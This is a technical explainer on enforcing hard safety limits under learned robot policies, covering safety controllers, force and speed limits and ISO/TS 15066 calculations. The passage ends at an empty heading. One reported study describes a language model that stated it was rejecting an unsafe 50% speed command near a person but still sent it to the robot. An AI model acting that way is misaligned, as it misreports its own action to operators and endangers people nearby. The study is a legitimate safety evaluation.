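# Where hard safety limits are enforced in robots with end-to-end learned control

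## From separate control modules to one learned policy

A robot that works near people needs limits on how hard it may push, when it must stop and where it may go. For decades, engineers built robot software from separate programs, and the points where one program passed its result to the next were natural places to write these limits. Many newer robots run on a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "hand me the cup" and outputs movement. No line of code in that network sets the maximum force. The limits that engineers can read and test are in the conventional components that remain around the network, and robots vary considerably in how many of these they keep.

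The older arrangement, called the modular stack, splits robot software into perception, planning and control modules with defined inputs and outputs. When a robot arm has to hand a cup to a person, for example, a detector turns the camera images into a list of objects, with coordinates for the cup, the table and the person's open hand. The planner uses that list to compute a path, a sequence of arm positions from the cup to a point just short of the hand. The trajectory controller assigns a time to each position on the path. Then, hundreds of times a second, it compares each joint's actual position with its intended one and calculates the torque (turning force) the joint needs. The motor drive, the power electronics behind each joint, converts the torque command into electric current.

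Engineers can set a limit at each of these handovers. They can write a rule that uses the object list, such as slowing the robot when a person's hand comes within 30 cm of the gripper. They can also restrict the path, for example by requiring a 10 cm margin around a person's head. Further down, the trajectory controller can cap joint speed and torque, and the drive can cap current. Engineers can also test each rule separately. For example, they can feed the planner ten thousand invented object lists and count the paths that break the margin, without running a robot.

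### The same cup, with a learned policy

In robotics, a policy is the rule that picks a robot's next action from its sensor readings. An end-to-end policy is one learned model that maps sensor readings, and often an instruction, directly to motion commands, so it does the jobs of both the detector and the planner. An end-to-end policy built on a model pretrained on images and text is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own body as inputs, and numerical robot actions as output. The company's most advanced VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, controls full humanoids "from feet to fingertips" (Google DeepMind, July 2026).

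Some robots use a large pretrained model only to recognise objects, or only to choose among ready-made skills such as "grab the cup". *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these uses from the VLA. The difference matters for safety because these robots still produce an object list or a plan that someone can check.

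A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes before it requests the next chunk. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common case in which the policy runs on a remote server and every chunk reaches the robot as a message. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), for example, a VLA called π0.5 sends ten joint targets at a time to a small arm. They are meant to be executed at 30 per second, so each chunk covers a third of a second of motion.

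A slower and very common setting for the cup example is 15 actions a second, the rate at which the *DROID* robot platform records them (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024). Thirteen institutions used this platform to collect training data. A robot that executes eight actions at that rate before running the policy again moves for 533 milliseconds on one set of images. If the person pulls their hand away at half a metre per second just after the cameras capture those images, the hand travels about 27 cm before a newer image can affect the robot's motion, plus the distance it covers while the model computes.

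A conventional controller normally runs beneath the policy, at a much higher rate. DROID passes its commands to a control library called Polymetis. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the Polymetis controller runs at about 1,000 cycles a second. If the policy produces 15 actions a second, the controller completes about 67 feedback cycles for each action.

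Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, call position controllers of this kind the dominant interface for learned manipulation. The controller on their arm, a Franka FR3, computes the torque for each joint as

torque = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × joint velocity + a feedforward term

The policy supplies only the target position. If the stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian (a round number, for illustration) and the target is 0.1 radian ahead of a joint at rest, the first term is 10 newton-metres. If the policy places the target 0.5 radian ahead, on the far side of a person's arm, the term rises to 50 newton-metres. That torque produces a push of 100 newtons half a metre from the joint, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load.

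Before sending a command to the robot, Bronars and colleagues' software clamps each torque to a maximum and limits its rate of change to 990 newton-metres per second. The rate limit delays the 50 newton-metre push by about 50 milliseconds, but only the torque clamp can cap it. Setting the controller to be compliant doesn't guarantee that the robot will yield to contact. The same team trained one policy that held its pose stiffly through a compliant controller, and another that yielded to contact through a stiff one.

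In *ENPIRE* (2026), a policy sends targets at 30 Hz to joint controllers that run at 100 Hz. The gripper instead closes until it reaches a commanded torque limit, whatever the object's width. This is less likely to crush a paper cup than closing to a fixed width such as 60 mm.

The table sets the two versions of the handover side by side.

| Interface | Modular stack | Robot with a VLA | A limit that fits there |
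|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Cup, table and hand, with coordinates | Gone | Slow down within 30 cm of a hand |
| Planned path | The whole route to the hand | Gone; a chunk covers only the next fraction of a second or so | Keep 10 cm from the head |
| Commanded pose or joint target | From the trajectory controller | From the policy | Joint range, speed, a fixed wall in space |
| Joint torque | From the trajectory controller | From the low-level controller | Maximum torque |
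| Motor current | From the drive | From the drive | Maximum current |

Replacing separate control modules with a vision-language-action model (VLA) removes the part of the software that held explicit facts about the person, such as the position of their head. A cap on elbow torque still works because it depends only on the elbow. But a VLA does not output the head's position, so an engineer who wants a 10 cm margin around the head has to get that position from another sensor or model.

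MoveIt Pro, a commercial robot software product from PickNik, does roughly this. *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, a part of its manual, describes a geometric model of the surroundings that runs alongside the policy. This model brings back the object list as a separate copy that the policy does not use. The software checks every point of each action chunk for joint limits and for collisions with the model, and rejects any chunk that fails. It also stops the run if a force reading exceeds a set threshold.

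PickNik openly acknowledges that the copy has gaps. The software does not check for obstacles missing from the model. It also reads the rules on permitted contact only once, at the start, so if a task involves touching a modelled object and nobody has allowed that contact beforehand, every chunk from the first touch onwards fails the check. For one common type of gripper control, the only protection is a clamp on position, so a policy can open the gripper while it is holding something, such as a cup of hot coffee over someone's lap.

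Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has also replaced the conventional low-level controller with a learned one. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that turns sensor data into joint targets 200 times a second. A second network, with 10 million parameters, tracks those targets and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Limits can still be placed on the joint targets, but they are only as reliable as the second network's tracking. A limit that doesn't depend on a learned component has to be enforced between the second network and the motors.

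### The safety controller was always separate

Industrial robots never relied on the planner for safety, so replacing it with a learned policy did not remove the protection they depended on. A planner is a large program full of approximations, and no careful engineer would trust it to protect a worker from injury.

The protection comes from safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping the robot when someone opens the gate of its cell. These functions run on a safety controller, a separate computer that is built to a functional safety standard and can stop the drives. If the planner sends the cup towards the person's face at full speed, a safety controller with a speed limit stops the arm, whatever caused the wrong command. A VLA can replace the planner without any change to the safety controller.

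Humanoids are also getting their own safety controllers. The warehouse robot Digit now has one, along with an emergency stop switch, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Because a two-legged robot falls over without power, the switch keeps the actuators powered until the robot has come to a controlled stop.

heise puts the controller's safety functions at performance level d. A performance level, or PL, is a grade from a to e for how reliably a safety function works, and it comes from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The sensor maker Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the scale in dangerous failures per hour, from the 2006 edition of the standard. PL a allows anything below one in ten thousand, and PL e requires less than one in ten million. PL d lies between one in ten million and one in a million. Ordinary factory robots sit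 at the same grade: Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Performance*, a page from an industrial robot manual, rates the safety modules at PL d.

A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year. At PL d, a given safety function would fail dangerously between about one and nine times a year across that fleet. A dangerous failure means the function is unavailable if needed, so it can injure someone only if the need arises during the failure.

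The grade measures how reliably a limit is enforced, not whether the limit is sensible. A PL d speed limit of one metre per second will very reliably hold the robot to that speed, even next to a full cup, where it may be too fast. According to the German accident insurers' body DGUV, the grade depends on hardware and architecture, including redundancy and testing, component failure rates, the share of faults the system detects, and faults that strike both channels at once. A VLA can reach for the wrong place without any component failing, so this kind of calculation doesn't cover such errors. The grade therefore applies to the safety controller and not to the policy.

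### What the published code does

Much of the work on VLAs is done in laboratories with publicly available code, where there can be few checks between the model and the motors. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, May 2026) reports that the deployment script of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, sends raw outputs to the motors with no bounds checking. It also reports that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, streams its actions over a network connection without validation. LeRobot, an open-source robot learning library, does include a component for bounds, but Gupta calls it easy to omit.

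Gupta makes these statements in one sentence of the introduction and doesn't describe how the code was inspected. The code supports a weaker claim. OpenVLA's *deploy.py* is a server that receives an image and an instruction, runs the model and returns the action to the program that sent the request. It contains no bounds check, as Gupta writes, but it also doesn't drive any motors, so whether the action is checked depends on the program that receives it.

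For π0, that other end can be seen in a client program, a copy of which the user s3y has posted. The program connects a DROID robot to a server running models of the π0 family. It receives ten actions and executes eight, as in the cup example above. Before sending each action to the arm, the program clips every number in it to the range from −1 to 1. This crude bound caps the commanded joint velocities but doesn't account for where anybody's hand is. The program also rounds the gripper command to one extreme or the other, so a change in the model's output from 0.51 to 0.49 would make the gripper drop the cup. An operator can end a run from the keyboard, but if the program is waiting for the server, the interruption takes effect only after the server call has finished.

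All of this is research code, written for a lab bench with a researcher present, and it doesn't show what companies ship. Even in the lab, there is another layer between this code and the motors. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses the same Franka arm as Bronars and colleagues, and lists velocity limits in the arm's firmware, which apply even if the policy's code sets none. Gupta's own experiments, which ran in simulation on other policies, mostly concern which signals warn that a policy is about to fail.

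Still, the finding matters because a company that adopts an open model gets the model and the thin script, and has to supply the rest. In its model card, Google DeepMind recommends that testers use low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, along with functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Kim and colleagues explain more generally that training a model to behave safely does not create a run-time boundary that the model cannot bypass.

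## What makes a constraint hard, and the places where it can be enforced

A hard constraint is a limit that meets three conditions. It must hold for every possible policy output, including nonsense. A component that the policy cannot override or bypass must enforce it. There must also be evidence that bounds how often that component fails.

Suppose a safety controller rated PL d limits the torque at a robot's elbow to 30 newton-metres. The controller stops the drives when the torque exceeds that limit, whether the policy sets its target 0.1 radian ahead of the joint, sets it 0.5 radian ahead, or outputs random numbers. The policy has no way to change the limit. The PL d rating bounds how often the safety function itself can fail.

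The clipping in the DROID client program is a weaker constraint. It applies to every command the program receives, and the model cannot edit the script. But nobody has established how often the script fails, and a second program could bypass it by sending its own commands to the arm.

Whether a policy can bypass a limit often depends on who can change the settings. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, nobody can disable the basic collaborative safety of the company's arms, but the standards allow people to configure, deactivate or mute certain functions. A VLA that only outputs joint targets can't access those settings, but an AI agent with a login to the robot's network might be able to. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires a security assessment, and it requires manufacturers to protect configuration data if a cyber threat could create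 a safety risk.

### Penalties, prompts and alarms

Developers also use softer measures that can look like hard constraints, such as a penalty in training. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for completing a handover and loses 100 for pushing too hard. A movement that completes the handover but has a 0.5% chance of pushing too hard has an expected score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while standing still scores 0. Training will therefore favour the risky movement even when the penalty works as designed.

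Another is a written instruction. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, put five safety rules in the prompt of language models that direct a humanoid through commands such as "walk forward". One rule capped speed at 30% when a person was within a metre. In tests with simulated sensor readings and the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini broke the rules 19 times in 500 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 four times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. When the researchers shortened the history to save cost, Gemini broke a rule once and GPT-4o-mini 36 times. These are small models, and old ones by now, but one error shows why a prompt is a poor place for a limit. When an operator asked for 50% speed with a person 0.6 m away, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it was rejecting the command but still sent it to the robot at 50%.

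An alarm leaves the robot moving until somebody reacts. If an engineer wires the alarm directly to the drives, the combination may pass all three tests, as long as the failure rate includes the times the alarm should have sounded but didn't.

### Five places for a limit

The lowest place to enforce a constraint is in the robot's body and drives. A motor too weak to crush a hand limits force without any software. Drives measure current and joint angle, and control loops at this level run about 1,000 times a second, so a cap can act within roughly a millisecond. Some robots can sense more, such as Gene.01, a humanoid whose skin detects force, proximity, pressure, contact and temperature (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026).

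The safety controller on a Universal Robots arm limits joint positions and speeds, force and speed at the tool and elbow, and the arm's momentum and power. It can also keep the arm behind up to eight virtual planes. DGUV lists similar core limits for robots that may touch people: force or torque, speed, and position. Speed is on the list partly because the arm keeps moving while the system reacts to a force reading. A certified stop reacts in milliseconds, but the arm then needs time to come to rest.

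A shield sits between the policy and the motors, where it can check each proposed action against a model of the surroundings. *VLPSA* (2026), a shield that covers the robot's full body and anything it is holding, works on single actions because VLAs deliver action chunks more slowly than the control loop runs. At 15 actions a second, a shield has at most 67 milliseconds for each one. Earlier shields for VLAs have substantially improved collision avoidance, but a shield can account only for obstacles in its model.

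The policy gets the richest information, since it receives the images and the instruction, but it is slow. In *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the VLA run on a real arm computed new actions twice a second, and Bajrami and colleagues' cloud models typically took four to six seconds per command. Developers still put stop behaviour at this level. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in an earlier model, with the warning that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

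Light curtains and laser scanners installed in the building can detect people and trigger a stop through the robot's safety inputs. In the Fraunhofer laboratory where Bajrami and colleagues work, four ultrasonic beacons locate a humanoid to within 2 cm, up to 100 times a second. At that maximum rate, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.5 cm between readings, so a boundary there needs a margin of at least 3.5 cm plus the stopping distance.

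| Place | Holds for every policy output? | Can the policy bypass it? | Evidence on its failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and drives | Yes | No | Yes for certified parts; otherwise often none |
| Safety controller | Yes | No, if its settings are locked | Yes, typically PL d |
| Shield | Yes, for obstacles in its model | No, if every command passes through it | Rarely |
| The policy itself | No | Yes | Test results only |
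| Equipment in the building | Yes | No | Yes, with safety-rated sensors |

### The case for enforcement outside the policy

The argument for putting hard limits outside the policy has four premises:

1. Where a robot could seriously injure someone, its dangerous failure rate must be very low, and evidence must bound it.
2. Nobody can yet show such a rate for a learned policy.
3. Engineers can show it for a simpler component.
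4. The constraint can be stated in quantities that this component measures.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Spread over 24 hours, 10,000 movements is about 417 an hour. To stay below one dangerous movement in a million hours, the upper end of PL d, the robot would have to make fewer than one dangerous movement in 417 million. Even if only one mistake in a thousand could hurt anybody, the policy would have to make fewer than one mistake in 417,000 movements, compared with one in 100 at 99%.

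Not every robot needs this. Much weaker evidence may be enough for a light arm that can push with only a few newtons, but not if the arm is holding a boiling kettle. The requirement therefore depends on both the robot and the task, which is awkward for a general-purpose robot whose owner can ask for anything.

A policy trained by imitation reproduces the behaviour in its demonstrations, but, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains, nothing in that training enforces safety when the robot runs. Developers can test the policy instead, but confirming a very low failure rate takes a long time. If a robot runs for N hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N per hour, because a robot that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes three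 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot running continuously.

Current tests fall far short of this. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models steering a robot arm through scenes with a built-in hazard, such as a laptop lying between a cup and its coaster. The models caused harm, or came close to it, in 9% to 77% of runs. *LEASH* then added a safety policy and a second AI model that reviews the task, each action and each release of the gripper. With these checks, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs. By the same rule, its true harm rate could still be 1.1%, or about one hazardous scene in 92. The runs took roughly 249 seconds each, or about 19 hours in total.

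A big fleet could collect the missing hours. A thousand robots running day and night log three million hours in 125 days. But the count restarts when the company retrains the policy, and hours in an empty warehouse are weak evidence of how the robots will behave when a child walks in.

A proof would make the counting unnecessary. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines a region of states from which a camera-based policy always attains its maximum possible task success, and adds a recovery controller that keeps the robot inside that region. This is a guarantee for a learned policy, but it covers task success rather than safety, holds only inside the region, and depends on the extra controller.

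Another approach is to use hardware modelled on certified safety systems. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run AI perception on two redundant processors, aiming for PL d. This protects against the failure of one processor, but if both run the same network, they will make the same perception errors, such as failing to detect a child.

Safety training can also cut harm rates sharply. Chen and colleagues reduced hazardous completions on a real arm to two in 500 trials, but that rate is still several orders of magnitude too high for a hard constraint.

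A simpler component is easier to verify, and a torque limit needs only a sensor, a comparison and a switch. On Universal Robots' arms, two independent channels monitor each other so that no single fault can disable the safety function, which the certification company TÜV Rheinland has assessed at Performance Level d (PL d).

The component can fail when the information it depends on is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It travels 0.30 m before it reacts and 0.45 m while braking, so with a 0.20 m margin it needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If a hidden pallet leaves only 0.80 m that the robot can count on, it should not proceed. But a checker whose out-of-date map shows an empty aisle will approve the movement, even though the checker itself is working correctly. Noisy sensors cause a milder version of this problem.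 In Bajrami and colleagues' tests, three of the cloud models' 61 violations happened when the measured distance to the person was acceptable but the true distance wasn't. A wider margin can compensate for ten centimetres of noise, but not for a pallet missing from the map.

So the third premise is most reliable for limits on the robot's own joints, and becomes less reliable as the component needs to know more about the room.

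### Hazards that depend on meaning

The fourth premise is the weakest. Bajrami and colleagues themselves use "hard constraint" for a rule whose trigger and required response a machine can check from measured values, such as "stop if a person is closer than 0.5 m". Their example of a rule that doesn't fit is "do not hand the tool blade-first". A robot can stay within every limit on force, speed and position and still pass someone a knife with the blade pointing at their palm.

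The safety controller is unlikely to detect that the arm is holding a dangerous object. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system neither protects the end effector (the gripper or tool) nor monitors how it functions. The controller can check the payload's mass, but that doesn't distinguish a knife from a spatula of the same weight.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of hazard with pairs of tasks that differ in meaning but need nearly the same motion, so a limit on the motion can't separate them. They trained a VLA only on the safe versions and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The robot completed the safe handovers to the "baby" in 89% of trials and the hazardous one in 82%.

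An engineer can sometimes turn a constraint that depends on meaning into a geometric one. If a fixture always holds the knife the same way in the gripper, the direction of the blade follows from the direction of the tool, and a certified limit on tool orientation can keep the blade pointing at the floor. This doesn't work for a VLA that picks up any knife from any drawer, because the blade may point anywhere relative to the tool. The system then has to recognise the blade, probably with another learned model. Recognition alone isn't enough. On Zhu and colleagues' physical robot, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all failed to hand over a small knife safely. In three trials with the extra checks, the robot just moved the knife far away from the person's hand.

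### Modular guardrails and shared errors

In a February 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues propose dividing the work of keeping a robot safe. They distinguish physical safety from decision safety (whether an action suits the situation) and human-centred safety (whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy). They claim that no mechanism wholly inside the model, or confined to one layer of the software, can provide all three in an open-ended environment.

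Kim and colleagues support their claim by examining rival views. Some researchers want safety trained into the model. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but it leaves nothing to stop a wrong output from reaching the motors. Others add a single outside component. A motion filter prevents collisions but can't detect a dangerous knife handover. A language model that judges plans may detect it, but it can hallucinate or be manipulated, and it can't guarantee what the arm physically does. Modules that infer people's intentions and preferences can't stop the robot when their inferences are wrong.

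Kim and colleagues propose combining these in a guardrail that every command must pass through. A decision gate screens plans for meaning, and an action gate changes or blocks movements. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring software identifies the heat hazard and widens the zone around the child from 0.3 m to 1.0 m. The action gate then enforces the wider zone, slows the robot and sends it to a farther spot to put the pan down.

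This is a sensible way to turn meaning into numbers, but only the enforcement of those numbers is hard. If the monitoring software mistakes the hot pan for a cold one, the action gate will reliably enforce 0.3 m when it should enforce 1.0 m. A permanent 1.0 m zone would remove the dependence on recognition, but the robot could then never hand anyone a cup. The paper argues from scenarios like this one, which make a good case that single mechanisms leave gaps. Measurements are still needed to show how small those gaps become in the combined system.

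The paper recommends that the guardrail share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, and as little training data as possible. It acknowledges that this independence is hard to ensure when the guardrail is itself a foundation model, because models from different companies may share data, design choices and evaluation methods, and therefore fail on the same cases.

Suppose a policy gets one knife handover in 100 wrong, and a judge model misses one bad handover in 100. If the errors are independent, one handover in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If both models fail on the same handovers, such as those where a hand half hides the knife, the figure could be as high as one in 100. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge built on Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical and fire hazard but no property hazards. On the real arm, the VLA trained only on safe tasks threw away valuables in 41%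 of trials. These were separate tests and don't establish a common cause, but they show that a judge can offer no protection in a category where the policy often fails.

Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how much failure risk two models share. Without such a measurement, an engineer can't multiply the two error rates, and can claim an error rate no lower than one in 100 for the pair in the knife example.

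## Force limits

Force limits are among the easiest hard constraints to build, but engineers use the term for limits on four different quantities. A robot can stay within one of these limits while far exceeding another.

The simplest force limit is a cap on motor current or joint torque, but the force on a person also depends on the arm's geometry. For example, an arm might have an upper arm and forearm each 0.3 m long and an elbow limit of 30 newton-metres. When the elbow swings the hand sideways, the hand can push with at most 100 newtons. If the forearm presses on somebody's wrist 0.1 m from the elbow, it can push with 300 newtons. With the elbow bent only ten degrees from straight, the same torque can push the hand away from the shoulder with about 1,150 newtons.

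An estimated contact force takes the geometry into account. The controller calculates the torque each joint needs to carry the arm and produce its motion, subtracts this from the torque the motors actually deliver, and attributes the difference to contact. Any error in the model of the arm therefore becomes an error in the force estimate. If the robot is holding a 2 kg object that the model leaves out, the estimate shows a downward pull of about 20 newtons even when no one is touching the robot. When the robot presses down on someone, the same error offsets the first 20 newtons of that force.

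Dedicated sensors measure contact force directly. A wrist sensor avoids most of these modelling errors, but it detects only contacts beyond the wrist, so the elbow can press against someone's ribs undetected. Sensors all over the body, like the skin on the humanoid Gene.01, can detect such contacts.

Pressure on skin is force divided by contact area. Ten newtons over 10 square centimetres is a light touch, but the same force over one square millimetre produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. A robot's joint sensors can't distinguish a needle from a foam ball delivering the same energy, although *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) puts the pressure at roughly 1,000 newtons per square centimetre for the needle and below 50 for the ball.

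### Trapped and free body parts

The force a person can tolerate also depends on whether they can get away. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand between the gripper and a table. In transient contact, the robot pushes the body part, which can move aside. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the robotics committee at ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), makes this distinction. The standard classes contact lasting less than half a second as transient. One accident can include both types of contact, because a robot may hit a hand and then pin it.

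ISO/TS 15066, a specification published in 2016, sets force and pressure limits for each body region. The limits double for transient contact, except at the skull, forehead and face. They come largely from experiments on volunteers. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small metal surface against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Pain normally starts before injury, so staying below the pain threshold leaves some margin.

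In February 2025, ISO moved this material into ISO 10218-2, its standard for complete robot applications. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force and pressure limits are unchanged and are now in Annex M. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* labels that annex "informative", which makes it guidance and not a requirement. The gripper maker Robotiq says that following these limits, such as 140 newtons for a clamped hand or finger, has nonetheless become the industry benchmark. The EU listed the standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who apply it can now presume that they meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

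The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. A company can still use the limits for a home robot, but they are based on data from healthy adults, which are a poor guide to how hard a robot may press on a toddler.

### From a force to a speed

In an impact, most of the force comes from the robot's momentum, so a torque cap does little to reduce it. A limit on impact force therefore has to be enforced as a limit on speed. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a model with two masses and a spring. The robot moves at speed v and has an effective mass m<sub>R</sub>, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The body part is at rest and has mass m<sub>H</sub>, and its tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k.

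The spring pushes hardest when it is most compressed. At that moment, the robot and the body part move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at m<sub>R</sub>v / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the robot's initial kinetic energy leaves the energy in the spring:

½μv², where μ = m<sub>R</sub>m<sub>H</sub> / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>)

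The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/2k, so

F²/2k = ½μv², and therefore v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's force limit as 140 newtons, stiffness as 25 newtons per millimetre and effective mass as 40 kg. The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for transient contact. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 400/50 = 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. At that speed, the chest compresses by 11 mm and absorbs 1.57 joules.

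*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes the specification as assuming a fully inelastic collision, one with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

Their more serious objection is to how the standard treats clamping. If the person's back is against a wall, the chest can't recoil, so the body behaves as if its mass were infinite and μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg. At that value, the clamped force limit of 140 newtons gives a speed limit of 0.28 metres per second. The standard lowers the permitted force but leaves μ at 8 kg, which gives a speed limit of 0.31 metres per second. At that speed, a chest that cannot move would take about 157 newtons, 12% over the limit. The gap is widest for the neck, hands and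 arms, which are light and normally avoid much of the impact by moving.

The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The standard estimates it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, whatever the arm's pose. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a Franka Panda arm without a gripper, at points 5 cm apart across its workspace and in 20 directions at each point. The standard's fixed value usually made the arm slower than necessary, but it allows too much speed in poses where the effective mass is higher than that value.

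The table gives average speed limits in metres per second, with the right-hand columns calculated from the reported percentages. The limits are higher than in the worked example mainly because the Panda is light and carries no load.

| Body region | Free to move, mass calculated for each pose | Possibly trapped, mass calculated for each pose | Possibly trapped, standard's fixed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
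| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

### Enforcement beneath a learned policy

A robot needs both a torque cap in the drives and a speed limit in the safety controller, and both apply regardless of what a VLA commands. The speed limit bounds the impact force, and the torque cap helps bound the force that follows if the robot pins someone. In the chest example, an arm arriving at 1.5 metres per second would exert about 670 newtons even if the motors lost power at the moment of contact.

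The safety controller can't choose the right speed because it has no reliable way to identify the nearest body part and any wall behind it. As the table shows, the limit for a free hand is about ten times the limit for a face. The engineer therefore has to assume the worst case, which for the Panda is contact with a face. This limits the robot to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if it could trap the face. At 0.10 metres per second, moving a cup 60 cm towards somebody takes six seconds.

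Zanella and colleagues calculate that an arm could often move more than ten times faster if the system could identify which body part the arm might hit and confirm that nothing would trap it. But the speed limit would then depend on correct recognition, like the wider zone around the child in the hot-pan example. An engineer can reduce this dependence with a fixed virtual plane that keeps the arm below shoulder height. The arm then can't reach a standing adult's face, but it could still hit the face of someone bending down.

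Software can also limit energy directly with a virtual energy tank, a variable that tracks how much energy may still be put into the arm. Commands that add energy to the arm reduce this amount, and the software weakens them when little remains. Benzi and colleagues use such a tank to keep a robot within the ISO/TS 15066 limits, and their method can change the limit according to which body region is nearest. With 1.57 joules in the tank, the example robot could reach 0.56 metres per second. This is slightly below the formula's 0.63 because an energy limit set this way treats the chest as immovable.

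The tank works without information about the controller's goal, which makes it attractive for learned policies. Zanella and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that learned to complete its task within an energy budget. They also list the difficulties. The budget can run out before the task is finished if it is too small, and it doesn't protect people if it is too large. Even with a suitable budget, the robot can release the energy dangerously fast, so the software has to limit power as well. Many existing designs are also specific to one task, which is a problem for a general-purpose robot. Unless the tank runs on a safety-rated computer, its failure rate has no established bound.

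### When the task and the limit conflict

A knife can stay well within a force limit and still cut someone. If a designer limits pressure on skin to 100 newtons per square centimetre and the edge touches 0.01 square centimetres, the permitted force is one newton, which is hardly enough to slice bread. When pressure is the limiting quantity, halving the contact area also halves the permitted speed. Zanella and colleagues found no controllers that actively manage contact area. In practice, the engineer has to cover the blade or keep people out of reach.

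Other jobs need more force than a person can safely take. For example, a humanoid might lift a 15 kg box by squeezing it between its palms. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each palm must press with 147 newtons, which is above the 140 newtons allowed on a clamped hand. Fingers caught between a palm and the box would take that full force. The robot could have a higher force limit for such jobs, but the policy must not select it. A safety controller could, for instance, permit the higher force only while the arms are inside an area that a light curtain protects.

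Picking up an object increases an arm's effective mass, which lowers its speed limit. Under the standard's rule, an arm with 20 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 10 kg. A 5 kg object raises that to 15 kg and lowers the speed limit for contact with a chest that is free to move from 0.63 to 0.54 metres per second. If the safety controller goes on enforcing 0.63, an impact can reach 327 newtons. In a conventional program, an engineer can add a line that declares the new payload after each grasp, but a VLA only outputs a command to close the gripper. The safe choice is to set the limit for the heaviest object the robot may lift, which in this example makes the empty arm 14% slower than it needs to be.

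The model suits humanoids poorly because it has only one robot mass, one body part and one point of contact. If a humanoid closes both arms around somebody, each arm prevents the person from recoiling from the other, so both contacts need the clamped limits, even if either arm alone would only have pushed the person aside. If a rigid 60 kg humanoid walks into a free-standing person's chest at one metre per second with its whole mass behind the contact, the formula gives a force of about 775 newtons. To stay at 280 newtons, it would have to walk at 0.36 metres per second, roughly a quarter of normal human walking speed. Zanella and colleagues call for models that represent several contacts at once and the linked parts of the robot's and the person's bodies.

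### Bodies that cannot push hard

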